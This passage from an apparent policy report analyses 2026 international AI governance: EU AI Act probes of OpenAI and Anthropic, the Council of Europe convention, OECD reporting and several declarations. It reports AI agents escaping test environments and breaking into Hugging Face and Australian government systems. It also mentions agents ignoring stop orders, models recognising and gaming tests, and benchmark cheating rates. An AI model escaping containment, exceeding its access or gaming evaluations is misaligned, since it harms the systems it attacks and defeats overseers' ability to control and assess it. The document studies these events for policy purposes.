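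On 6 November, the Office sent both companies more specific questions about how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had occurred in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said the companies had filed incident reports but the Commission still had no overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. In the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI models had generated more than 700 agents.

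The EU can compel companies to report incidents, while the UN's scientific panel has to rely on what they choose to disclose. This power helps when a company is hiding an incident, but the law has an important limit because companies can't report incidents they haven't detected. A regulator could narrow that gap by requiring developers to keep complete logs of what their agents do and to let outsiders search a sample.

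The Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, which cites people familiar with the matter. On 4 December a Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would not mean that either company had broken the law. A company has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings before any fine, and it can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

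### Does the law reach a laboratory?

Some lawyers say the Act does not cover these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. Without the exemption, every experiment would have to meet the full requirements, and researchers would find it harder to study dangerous behaviour, including misalignment.

The Commission reads the exemption more narrowly. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources describe a second argument, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

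Several details favour the Commission. The Act's exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and an agent that breaks into another company's servers is operating in those conditions. Under the Code, signatories should manage risks throughout a model's life, including its development before sale. The exemption is also weaker for any model that was already on the market when the company tested it.

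The companies can reasonably point out that the Act defines real-world testing as something a developer sets out to do, and that neither company planned for its agents to attack anyone. The Code is voluntary and cannot extend a law. A court might also hesitate to punish a company under a rule whose scope was so uncertain at the time. The summer's incidents happened before 2 August, when the Commission's power to fine began. Lawyers will probably argue about that date too, although the duties had already applied for a year.

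Even if the Commission wins, its reading of the Act would give the regulator no clear power over a test environment until a model escapes from it. The argument about risk assessment avoids this problem because it would make companies responsible for the precautions they take beforehand. That argument is more valuable for alignment, since developers increasingly use their most capable models internally before selling them.

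Under either argument, the Commission could penalise a company for poor security or a careless risk assessment without proving that its model was misaligned. That makes a successful case more likely, but the case would not determine whether the model was aligned.

### A treaty with few ratifications

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. The EU, the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan also took part in the negotiations. The convention requires its parties to ensure that activities throughout an AI system's life are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must assess and reduce risks, provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban.

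The article most closely related to alignment requires parties to take measures, where appropriate, to promote the reliability of AI systems and trust in their outputs. It sets no test, so a government could comply by passing a law on product quality that never mentions agents or deception.

The convention's exemptions are broad. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security, although those activities must still respect international law. For private companies, each party can either apply the convention's main obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures". The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records that Ukraine chose the second option. Since private companies build most frontier models, each party's choice largely determines how much the convention could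 affect alignment.

Research on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exception is clearer than the one in the EU's law because it depends on what a test might do, not on whether the developer intended to test outside the laboratory. A cybersecurity test with a live internet connection could therefore fall under the convention before anything went wrong.

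The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from members of the Council of Europe, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, which counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member of the Council. Albania became the 21st signatory a month later, according to the Council of Europe (2026), when ten of the other signatories, including Canada and Japan, had signed but not ratified. The convention does not appear to have entered into force by December 2026. It would take effect at least three months after the fifth ratification, so a fifth on 10 December would bring it into force on 1 April 2027.

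Once the treaty is in force, the parties will report to a conference of their own representatives, and each must have independent oversight at home. The conference will have no inspectors and no power to fine. Ratification changes little for AI developers in the EU, which already has a stricter law. The treaty could do more in a country that has no AI law and whose courts take human rights treaties seriously.

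### Reports that nobody checks

In its voluntary Hiroshima code of conduct, from October 2023, the G7 asks developers of advanced AI to identify and reduce risks, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, and invest in safety research. The code's list of risks includes models that copy themselves or train other models, which is the closest it comes to addressing loss of control. In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to find ways to monitor how companies applied the code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024).

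The OECD responded by launching a questionnaire in February 2025. Nineteen companies answered in the first round that April, according to *Reporting Framework* by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks* analysed 20 submissions. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that had pledged to take part. The OECD publishes the answers in full.

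The questions include risk identification, transparency, governance, the labelling of AI-generated content and safety research. Alignment has no section of its own, but developers can discuss it under testing or research. Companies answer in their own words, so one could complete the form by giving the rate at which its agents ignored an order to stop, and another by writing that it takes human oversight seriously. The answers can show which companies say they study alignment, but they are a poor basis for comparing how well their models behave.

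Nobody outside the companies checks whether their answers are true. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes that a listing on the OECD's website is not an endorsement or certification. Annual updates are encouraged but optional, and a company that stops reporting faces no penalty.

The scheme still has some value. Meltzer, Mir Teijeiro and colleagues (2026) found that preparing the reports helped companies internally and in dealing with outsiders. A company that writes down who can halt a release may discover that nobody has that authority. Public statements also give journalists and regulators something to compare with the company's later conduct. However, IT-Online reported that the OECD simplified the questionnaire in 2026 to attract smaller firms and businesses that use AI. This will probably raise the number of reports without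 adding much about frontier models.

### The three arrangements compared

| | Duty | Access to models | Penalty | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Binding on companies; the Code is optional | Weights, code and infrastructure on demand | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; removal from the market | Two rounds of questions; formal proceedings planned |
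| Council of Europe convention | Will bind states that ratify | None | None at international level | EU ratification; not apparently in force |
| G7 code and OECD reporting | Voluntary | None | None | About 20 reports in the first round |

Of the three, only the EU can obtain information that a company does not want to share. Its record is only four months long, and opening a first case after four months would be quick by the standards of European competition law, where investigations often take years. The lack of fines so far is therefore weak evidence that the law has failed. It is also too soon to say whether the Act has led any developer to change how it trains a model, which would be better evidence of success than a fine.

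### Market, courts or expertise

An international body that wanted to copy the EU would need to know whether the EU's market, courts or expertise matters most. The market gives foreign companies a reason to obey, because a developer that defies the Commission risks losing customers among about 450 million people. Courts make that pressure predictable, because a company can appeal against a decision but cannot ignore it. Expertise lets the regulator ask the right questions and understand the answers.

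The Next Web reports that the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026. The EU already had its market and courts as leverage, but it could not enforce these rules until August. UK AISI has no comparable law, and the UK market is much smaller, yet the institute has tested several Anthropic models before release. These few cases suggest that skilled testers can get a good deal of access from a company that wants their help. But that access depends on the company's goodwill, which is likely to end when a test threatens an important release.

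The EU can thus compel companies mainly through its market and its courts. Whether it can use that power on alignment, or only on paperwork and security, will depend on its expertise, much of which is borrowed from the panel. Its market power also protects Europeans less from misaligned AI than from most unsafe products. A company can respond to a strict rule by withdrawing its model from Europe. Europeans would then be unable to buy the model, but its agents could still attack a European server from a data centre in Texas.

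A more powerful state can also resist enforcement. After the Commission fined Google $1 billion under a different law in July 2026, President Trump threatened the EU with substantial tariffs. A UN agency or a new AI organisation would have no market of its own to put at risk in such a dispute, and no court that American or Chinese companies had to obey.

Such a body could still copy the Code's deadlines, its definition of a serious incident and its report on each model. These would work in any country, and the body could publish them as a common form. It would have to rely on its members' markets and courts for enforcement. Each member could pass a law that bars a model from sale unless the developer has filed the form and given the body's evaluators access. Ten medium-sized economies that did this together might influence a developer that would ignore any one of them. They would need to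 agree in advance to act on the same finding, because a company facing ten separate decisions could negotiate a different deal with each government.

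## How states' interests shaped the agreements of 2026

Medium-sized economies can together use their markets to pressure AI developers, but they host few of the computers that train frontier models. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the United States holds 75 per cent of the computing power of the 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China holds 15 per cent. An agreement that neither country joins can therefore cover at most a tenth of that power. The reluctant state in the earlier five-state example had the same share as the United States, and a weak rule that included it did better than a strict rule without it.

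Governments announced four main arrangements on advanced AI between September and November 2026.

| Arrangement | Who accepted it | Most computing power it could cover | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September | 20 countries and the European Commission | 10% | Testing, common standards, a possible institution |
| US-China incident channel, announced 26 September | The United States and China | 90% | Warning each other of AI incidents |
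| Paris Declaration, 9 November | Nine governments and nine companies | 10% through the governments | Evaluation, incident reports, shutdown |
| San Francisco Declaration, announced 15 November | The United States and nine partners | 85% | Chips and other supplies |

The figures of 10 and 85 per cent are upper limits that would be reached only if every other country with such a computer signed. Even then, the two texts that deal most directly with loss of control would cover the least computing power. The United States accepted only the two arrangements that leave its developers free to train and release models as they choose.

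Votes and signatures show what a government did, but seldom why. For example, the vote count alone did not explain why the United States voted in February against appointing the UN panel's members. Governments give reasons in speeches, but they choose the ones they want others to hear. A stated reason is more believable when it is unflattering or when the government accepts some loss to act on it. Where no official has given a reason, any explanation is an inference from what the government stood to gain.

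### A call without the leading powers

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, head the list of leaders who signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. The leaders note that capable AI systems have recently got round the safeguards in tests and entered real systems without permission. They make three demands, set out in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026):

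1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

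The Call does not mention alignment by name. The closest it comes is saying that AI must remain under human "direction, oversight and control". Its strictest demand is for mandatory tests, but the leaders address this to companies, which cannot make tests compulsory for their competitors. Only governments can do that, and the signatories did not promise to pass a law requiring the tests. They asked UN members only to "explore" the idea of the institution.

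The Finnish list of 21 September has 22 names, from 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries are Norway, Finland, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number of countries at 21. A country may have joined overnight, since the Call was still open for signature, or the higher figure may count Finland twice.

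Stanciuc lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the absentees. Most of the countries that did sign have no frontier AI developer, so a compulsory test would place little burden on their own companies and give their governments information they lack. This explanation is an inference. Australia, which signed, also had a more direct reason. On 23 September its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website in June and read non-public files, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

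On 22 September, President Trump told the General Assembly the reasons for the American refusal. According to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*, he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would keep it that way.

The other absences are harder to explain. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement when Britain chairs the G20, a club of large economies, in 2027. Britain may therefore have avoided a text that Washington was certain to reject. Chinese officials often say that people must keep control of AI, so they probably did not object to that part of the Call. They are more likely to have objected to giving outside evaluators access to Chinese models, because China has been reluctant to accept the transparency that arms control relies on.

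### Five governments at the Security Council

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's September debate, whereas only five delegations had raised it four years earlier. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes the Security Council's meeting of 23 September as its first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. The Council can pass binding resolutions, but any of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto them. France, which held the Council's presidency, had called a briefing, where members could set out their positions without having to agree on a text.

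France argued that AI gives more people access to knowledge that could help with cyber, chemical or biological attacks, which would bring AI within the Security Council's mandate. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that AI's capabilities must not develop faster than people's ability to understand, evaluate and control the risks. He asked states to write common rules within the UN and set up a global governance system, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the meeting. As a permanent member with a veto, France has more influence in the Council than in a larger body, which may be one reason it raised the subject there.

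The American representative, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, rejected new global structures. He said that you "cannot govern technology you do not understand" and that governments should use bodies such as the Council to share good practice and build expertise at home. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* also quotes his warning that international dialogue must not "drift towards global governance".

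China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for better regulation, emergency arrangements and cross-border cooperation. He also accused "certain major Powers" of using monopoly to keep their technological lead, and warned that rival blocs would end up with incompatible standards. He did not name the United States, but the description fits American limits on chip exports, and China would plainly gain if they ended. In the Council two months later, Fu again opposed "erecting technological barriers" and said the UN should be the main channel for governing technology, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). China has more potential allies in the UN than in the G7.

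Fu also promoted open-source AI, which suits the Chinese companies that publish their models' weights. He had some support from the American company Hugging Face, whose head, Clément Delangue, told the Council that the company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Comparable American tools had more restrictions.

The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, asked for rigorous tests of frontier models, government access to information about companies' activities, and stronger defences for when tests fail. He wanted states to agree on one set of global principles and standards. He said that Britain's AI Security Institute works "hand in glove" with the United States and the leading laboratories (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). British influence on alignment depends on that access,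 so Britain has an interest in standards that American companies will accept, though Miliband did not give this as a reason.

Russia's representative agreed that people must control AI, but said that each state should choose its own controls. He also wanted international dialogue to be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus. Consensus would let Russia block a text it disliked, and an intergovernmental forum would give the heads of American companies a smaller role. The Russian mission presented its concern as one of fairness, warning that Western states on the Council might bypass more inclusive forums and impose a self-serving approach to protect their lead in AI, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI. Russia can already veto a binding Council resolution, so this objection is mainly about who sets the agenda.

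The company heads asked for more international rules than the American government would accept. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises their requests:

- Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels for sharing threats. He said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align, monitor and secure them.
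- Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also wanted common tests for loss of control, ways for states to verify commitments, and a system for reporting incidents that matter to global security.
- Delangue suggested making companies share full records of what their agents do, and asked for more use of open-source tools.

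These requests serve the companies' interests too. One international test would cost a developer less than a separate test in each country, and Hugging Face's business depends on open models. But Altman's condition would be demanding if anyone enforced it, because no current method provides strong evidence that a frontier model is aligned. Altman did not propose that an international body decide when a company had met it.

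### Governing what nobody fully understands

Kratsios's argument is convincing against an alignment pass mark, because a treaty could lock in a test whose scores are a poor guide to how a model behaves outside it. It is much less convincing against reporting rules. A regulator can require a developer to report an agent's break-in at a hospital, keep the logs and let outsiders examine the model before anyone understands why the agent did it. Governments gain that understanding from the reports, logs and examinations. The members of the Montreal Protocol likewise began with modest limits and tightened them as the evidence improved.

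Ignorance is also a reason to hesitate over national rules, so it does not by itself show that international rules are worse. Kratsios answers that governments should first build expertise at home. Doing so first makes sense for countries with enough money and skilled staff, but most countries lack both, and AI agents from foreign companies can harm them while they wait.

The scientific panel replies that conclusive evidence may arrive too late to be useful. Whether that is enough to justify a testing rule depends on how much the rule lowers the risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rule costs 1 billion dollars a year and a severe loss of control would cost 500 billion. The rule pays for itself if it lowers the annual chance of such an event by at least 0.2 percentage points. A test that cut the chance from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent would save an average of 2.5 billion dollars a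 year. If models recognised the test and passed it, the chance might fall only to 0.9 per cent, and the rule would save an average of 0.5 billion dollars a year, half of what it cost.

In this example, a government doesn't need to fully understand AI, but it does need a rough idea of how well the rule works and an estimate of the danger. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the danger. Bengio told the Council that the dangers were "real and imminent", a stronger claim than the panel had made in its brief two days earlier. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bengio also asked for frontier AI to be licensed.

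The argument that "it may be too late" could justify almost any precaution, including a useless one. It works best for measures that impose little burden and that governments can withdraw if they prove mistaken, such as a common incident form. Mistakes in licensing could do more harm, because a refusal could delay a useful model for months. A regulator would also need a defensible test before refusing a licence.

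Within days of Kratsios's speech, Washington agreed to set up an incident channel with Beijing for the same poorly understood technology, which also suggests that scientific uncertainty was not its main objection. It objected to international rules that might bind its companies, and Trump's remarks about the American lead explain that objection better than uncertainty does.

### The Paris Declaration

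On 9 November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about 50 political leaders, company heads, researchers and others, many of them by video. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, so the United States joined the discussion but did not sign the resulting declaration.

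The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) deals with alignment more explicitly than the Call does. In it, governments, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework is to cover dangerous misuse and "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". The signatories treat misalignment as something evaluators should examine, but they do not define it or choose a test for it.

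They also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public collection of them. If laboratories used the same format, an outsider could see which harness and settings produced a score, which would help explain why two tests of the same model gave different results. Companies could still withhold embarrassing results by calling them sensitive, since the declaration does not specify who decides what is sensitive.

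Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks. They also promise mechanisms to shut down model operations "within their control", including in training and internal use. The shutdown promise is particularly relevant to the incidents of 2026 because several of them began in tests, and how far EU law applies to tests is disputed. It would not cover a copy of a model that had escaped to somebody else's computer, or an open-weight model after release, although the developers acknowledge the risk that users will remove an open-weight model's safeguards.

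Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers and recognise the need for clear liability when large-scale harm crosses borders. Governments and companies also plan to share early warnings and agree on how to classify incidents. A shared classification would be useful even without penalties, because reports are hard to compare if one company counts a blocked escape attempt as an incident and another does not.

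The Dutch government's list, published on 10 November, includes nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and Britain. It also includes nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. An earlier Canadian list, reported in NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026), has six governments, without Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain. It has ten companies, including Sakana AI, and four civil society groups.

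Google and Meta had not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Elon Musk's xAI, Amazon and all the Chinese developers are also missing from the Dutch list. Models from Google, xAI and Meta had some of the highest cheating rates in CheatBench. Those companies' absence matters if the least careful developer determines much of the risk, though the cheating rates do not show why they stayed out.

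Four signatories, Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft and OpenAI, are American. They could sign without their government because the declaration is a voluntary promise, not a treaty. Altman, Amodei and Delangue had already asked the Security Council for common standards or incident reporting, so their companies' signatures fit their public positions. The declaration also mentions giving the companies "legal certainty", so they may have hoped for clearer liability rules. However, a company cannot set up an American authority to check that it has kept a promise to run tests and build a shutdown control.

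One of the strongest sentences in the declaration commits the signatories to strict compliance with safety standards that competent national authorities have set or recognised. This requires nothing in a country whose authorities have not set or recognised any. France, Britain and Japan could strengthen the commitment by setting demanding standards of their own, but a French authority would still need an American company's cooperation to examine a model in California.

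Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the declaration's content but told Global News that voluntary promises fail without regulators to follow them up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*). Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties. Martin-Bariteau's criticism will look justified if the signatories have published no comparable test results by the end of 2027.

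### From "mandatory" to "where appropriate"

Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both the Call and the Paris Declaration. The declaration refers to the Call with approval, but its wording is weaker on most points that would limit a developer.

| Subject | The Call, September | The Paris Declaration, November |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | "Mandatory pre-deployment testing" | Developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
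| Evaluators' access | "Sufficient access to assess risks" | No stated level of access; evaluation is to fit "existing practices and arrangements" |
| Misalignment | Not named | Named as a risk for the common framework to cover |
| Capability thresholds | States would meet when systems cross them | Not mentioned |
| International institution | UN members should explore creating one | Signatories will explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" on incidents would help |
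| Verification | A task for the institution | Named as urgent, with no specific commitment |
| Incident reports | Governments should share them | Governments and companies should share them and agree on classification |

Incident reporting stayed in the text and became more detailed. It helps every government that might be attacked and places little burden on a careful company. The word "mandatory" was removed from the passage on testing, where it would have limited developers most. The companies that signed had the clearest interest in that change, and under the phrase about existing practices they don't have to offer evaluators more than they already do. These explanations are inferred from who benefits, because the declaration does not record who asked for which words.

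Governments may have wanted the softer wording as well. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. A compulsory international test would have been hard to reconcile with that position. The acknowledgement that open-weight models benefit research suits both Hugging Face and France, whose company Mistral publishes such models, but nothing in the declaration shows that either insisted on it.

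The institution and the thresholds may instead have been dropped because they were the parts of the Call closest to the "global governance" that Washington had rejected. Leaving them out would have made it easier for the United States to join later, and for Britain and Japan to sign without opposing their ally. If that was the plan, it brought in Britain and Japan but not the United States.

The 15 Call signatories missing from the Paris list did not necessarily object to it, since Macron's meeting was small and they may not have been invited. The European Commission had also signed the Call, but dpa-AFX's *Macron trommelt internationale Akteure zusammen* reports that the French list of participants included no official EU representative. The declaration therefore has no direct link to the one international authority with the legal power to demand a model's weights.

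### An incident channel between rivals

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington on 24 September, the day after the Council meeting. They agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence", and on a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House announcement, which scheduled the next exchange for November at the latest. The sentence announcing the channel does not define what counts as an incident.

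The channel is meant to keep an AI incident or misunderstanding from turning into a national security crisis, according to VOA (2026). If an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might take it for an attack by the American government. A quick message from Washington could prevent retaliation, but only if Washington knew about the escape and Beijing believed the explanation. Since developers sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, each government would also need good reporting from its companies.

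Both governments gain from avoiding such a mistake, and a channel does not require either to slow a developer down or reveal how a model works. That probably explains why they could agree on one but not on the Call's tests. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up to China while America was ahead. He put the lead at a year or more. His words are good evidence of motive, though he was also speaking to American voters before the midterm elections.

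VOA reported that by mid-November the channel was not yet working and senior officials still relied on direct contact with one another. Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said that the two sides would discuss how to warn each other about safety problems and share ways of testing advanced AI systems. Sharing testing methods would have been most relevant to alignment.

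The meeting between Xi and Trump did not produce a major breakthrough. China promised "greater cooperation" on AI and drug control in its account of the meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails", but this needs confirmation because the Chinese promise is much vaguer. The article also does not explain what the guardrails are, and without a description nobody could check whether either country had kept to them.

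Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls also remained open. The United States had tightened its limits on chip sales to China just before the summit. A narrow safety channel can survive such disputes, since each side needs it most when relations are bad. Joint testing is more fragile, because experts from both countries would have to travel, share equipment and trust each other with details of how models fail.

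### Chips without safety conditions

Four days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US State Department announced the San Francisco Declaration. The United States signed it with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. All ten belong to Pax Silica, an American-led project launched in December 2025 to make technology supplies more secure.

The signatories promise to act together against economic coercion and supply disruptions, and to stop the theft and smuggling of AI technology that could threaten national security. They also plan to protect the ports, power, communications and computer networks that the industry depends on. VOA's account mentions no duty to test a model or report an agent that ignores its instructions.

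The State Department has said that Pax Silica is not meant to isolate any country. China's foreign ministry responded to the declaration by opposing closed and exclusive groups. The declaration affects China without naming it, because the promise to stop smuggling supports export controls on China. It also serves Trump's publicly stated aim of keeping the American lead, whatever reasons the other nine governments had for joining.

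The coalition matters for alignment because its members could also use their control over supplies to enforce safety rules. Under the Secure Chips Agreement that Belfield proposed, a country could buy the best chips only if it accepted safeguards. The San Francisco signatories have begun to coordinate control of the supplies without requiring buyers to accept safeguards. They could later require, for example, that a buyer of 10,000 advanced chips report serious AI incidents. But the United States would have to agree, and it would probably face demands to accept the same condition at home.

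No government signed all three declarations, and China signed none. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed the Call and the San Francisco text, while Britain and Japan signed the Paris and San Francisco texts. These five governments evidently saw no conflict between supporting safety tests and joining an American technology coalition, and they could argue for a safety condition from inside it.

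### What smaller states sought

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, is open to every member state. The General Assembly created it in the same resolution as the scientific panel, whose preliminary report was ready for the meeting. The Dialogue cannot write binding rules. Its subjects include safe and trustworthy AI, human oversight, and the gap between countries that can build and assess AI systems and those that cannot.

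Developing countries have long wanted to close the gap in access to AI's benefits, and this is the aim that smaller states have managed to get into most of the year's texts. The leaders who signed the Call, including those of Kenya, Moldova and South Africa, wanted stronger oversight that would not widen the gap. They also asked for expertise and trusted evaluation in every region. This would help a country without a testing institute a good deal, since it could learn whether a model was safe in its own languages before its hospitals bought it.

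In Paris the request became a milder statement that networks of testers can make methods and results "more comparable and accessible" across regions. Publishing results is cheaper than training evaluators or giving them computers, so the countries that would have to pay had a reason to prefer this version, though their motive is again an inference. Sierra Leone was the only African signatory of the Paris text, and China's new World AI Cooperation Organization offers training that the declaration does not.

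Smaller states have a majority in the General Assembly, which helped them obtain the panel and the Dialogue, but votes there cannot give them access to a model. If Kenya proposed that all frontier developers must open their models to foreign testers, the proposal might win 150 votes and still have no effect on a laboratory in California or Hangzhou. Smaller states have more influence where companies want something from them, such as customers, electricity or sites for data centres, and they could ask for test results in return.

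On 24 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the Security Council that the Dialogue and the panel should help states agree on common baselines for frontier AI and common ways to evaluate and verify its risks. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he also wanted a multilateral framework to manage those risks, with independent oversight. His proposal keeps more of the Call than the Paris Declaration does, but it still depends on states that have refused such oversight.

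Britain plans to seek common standards through the G20, which includes both the United States and China. An agreement there could cover at least 90 per cent of the computing power in the panel's figures. But the G20 works by consensus, so Trump or Xi could block any requirement that slowed his own country's companies. Most smaller states, including Kenya, Moldova and Sierra Leone, are not members, so they would have to persuade members to bring up their need for testers and expertise.
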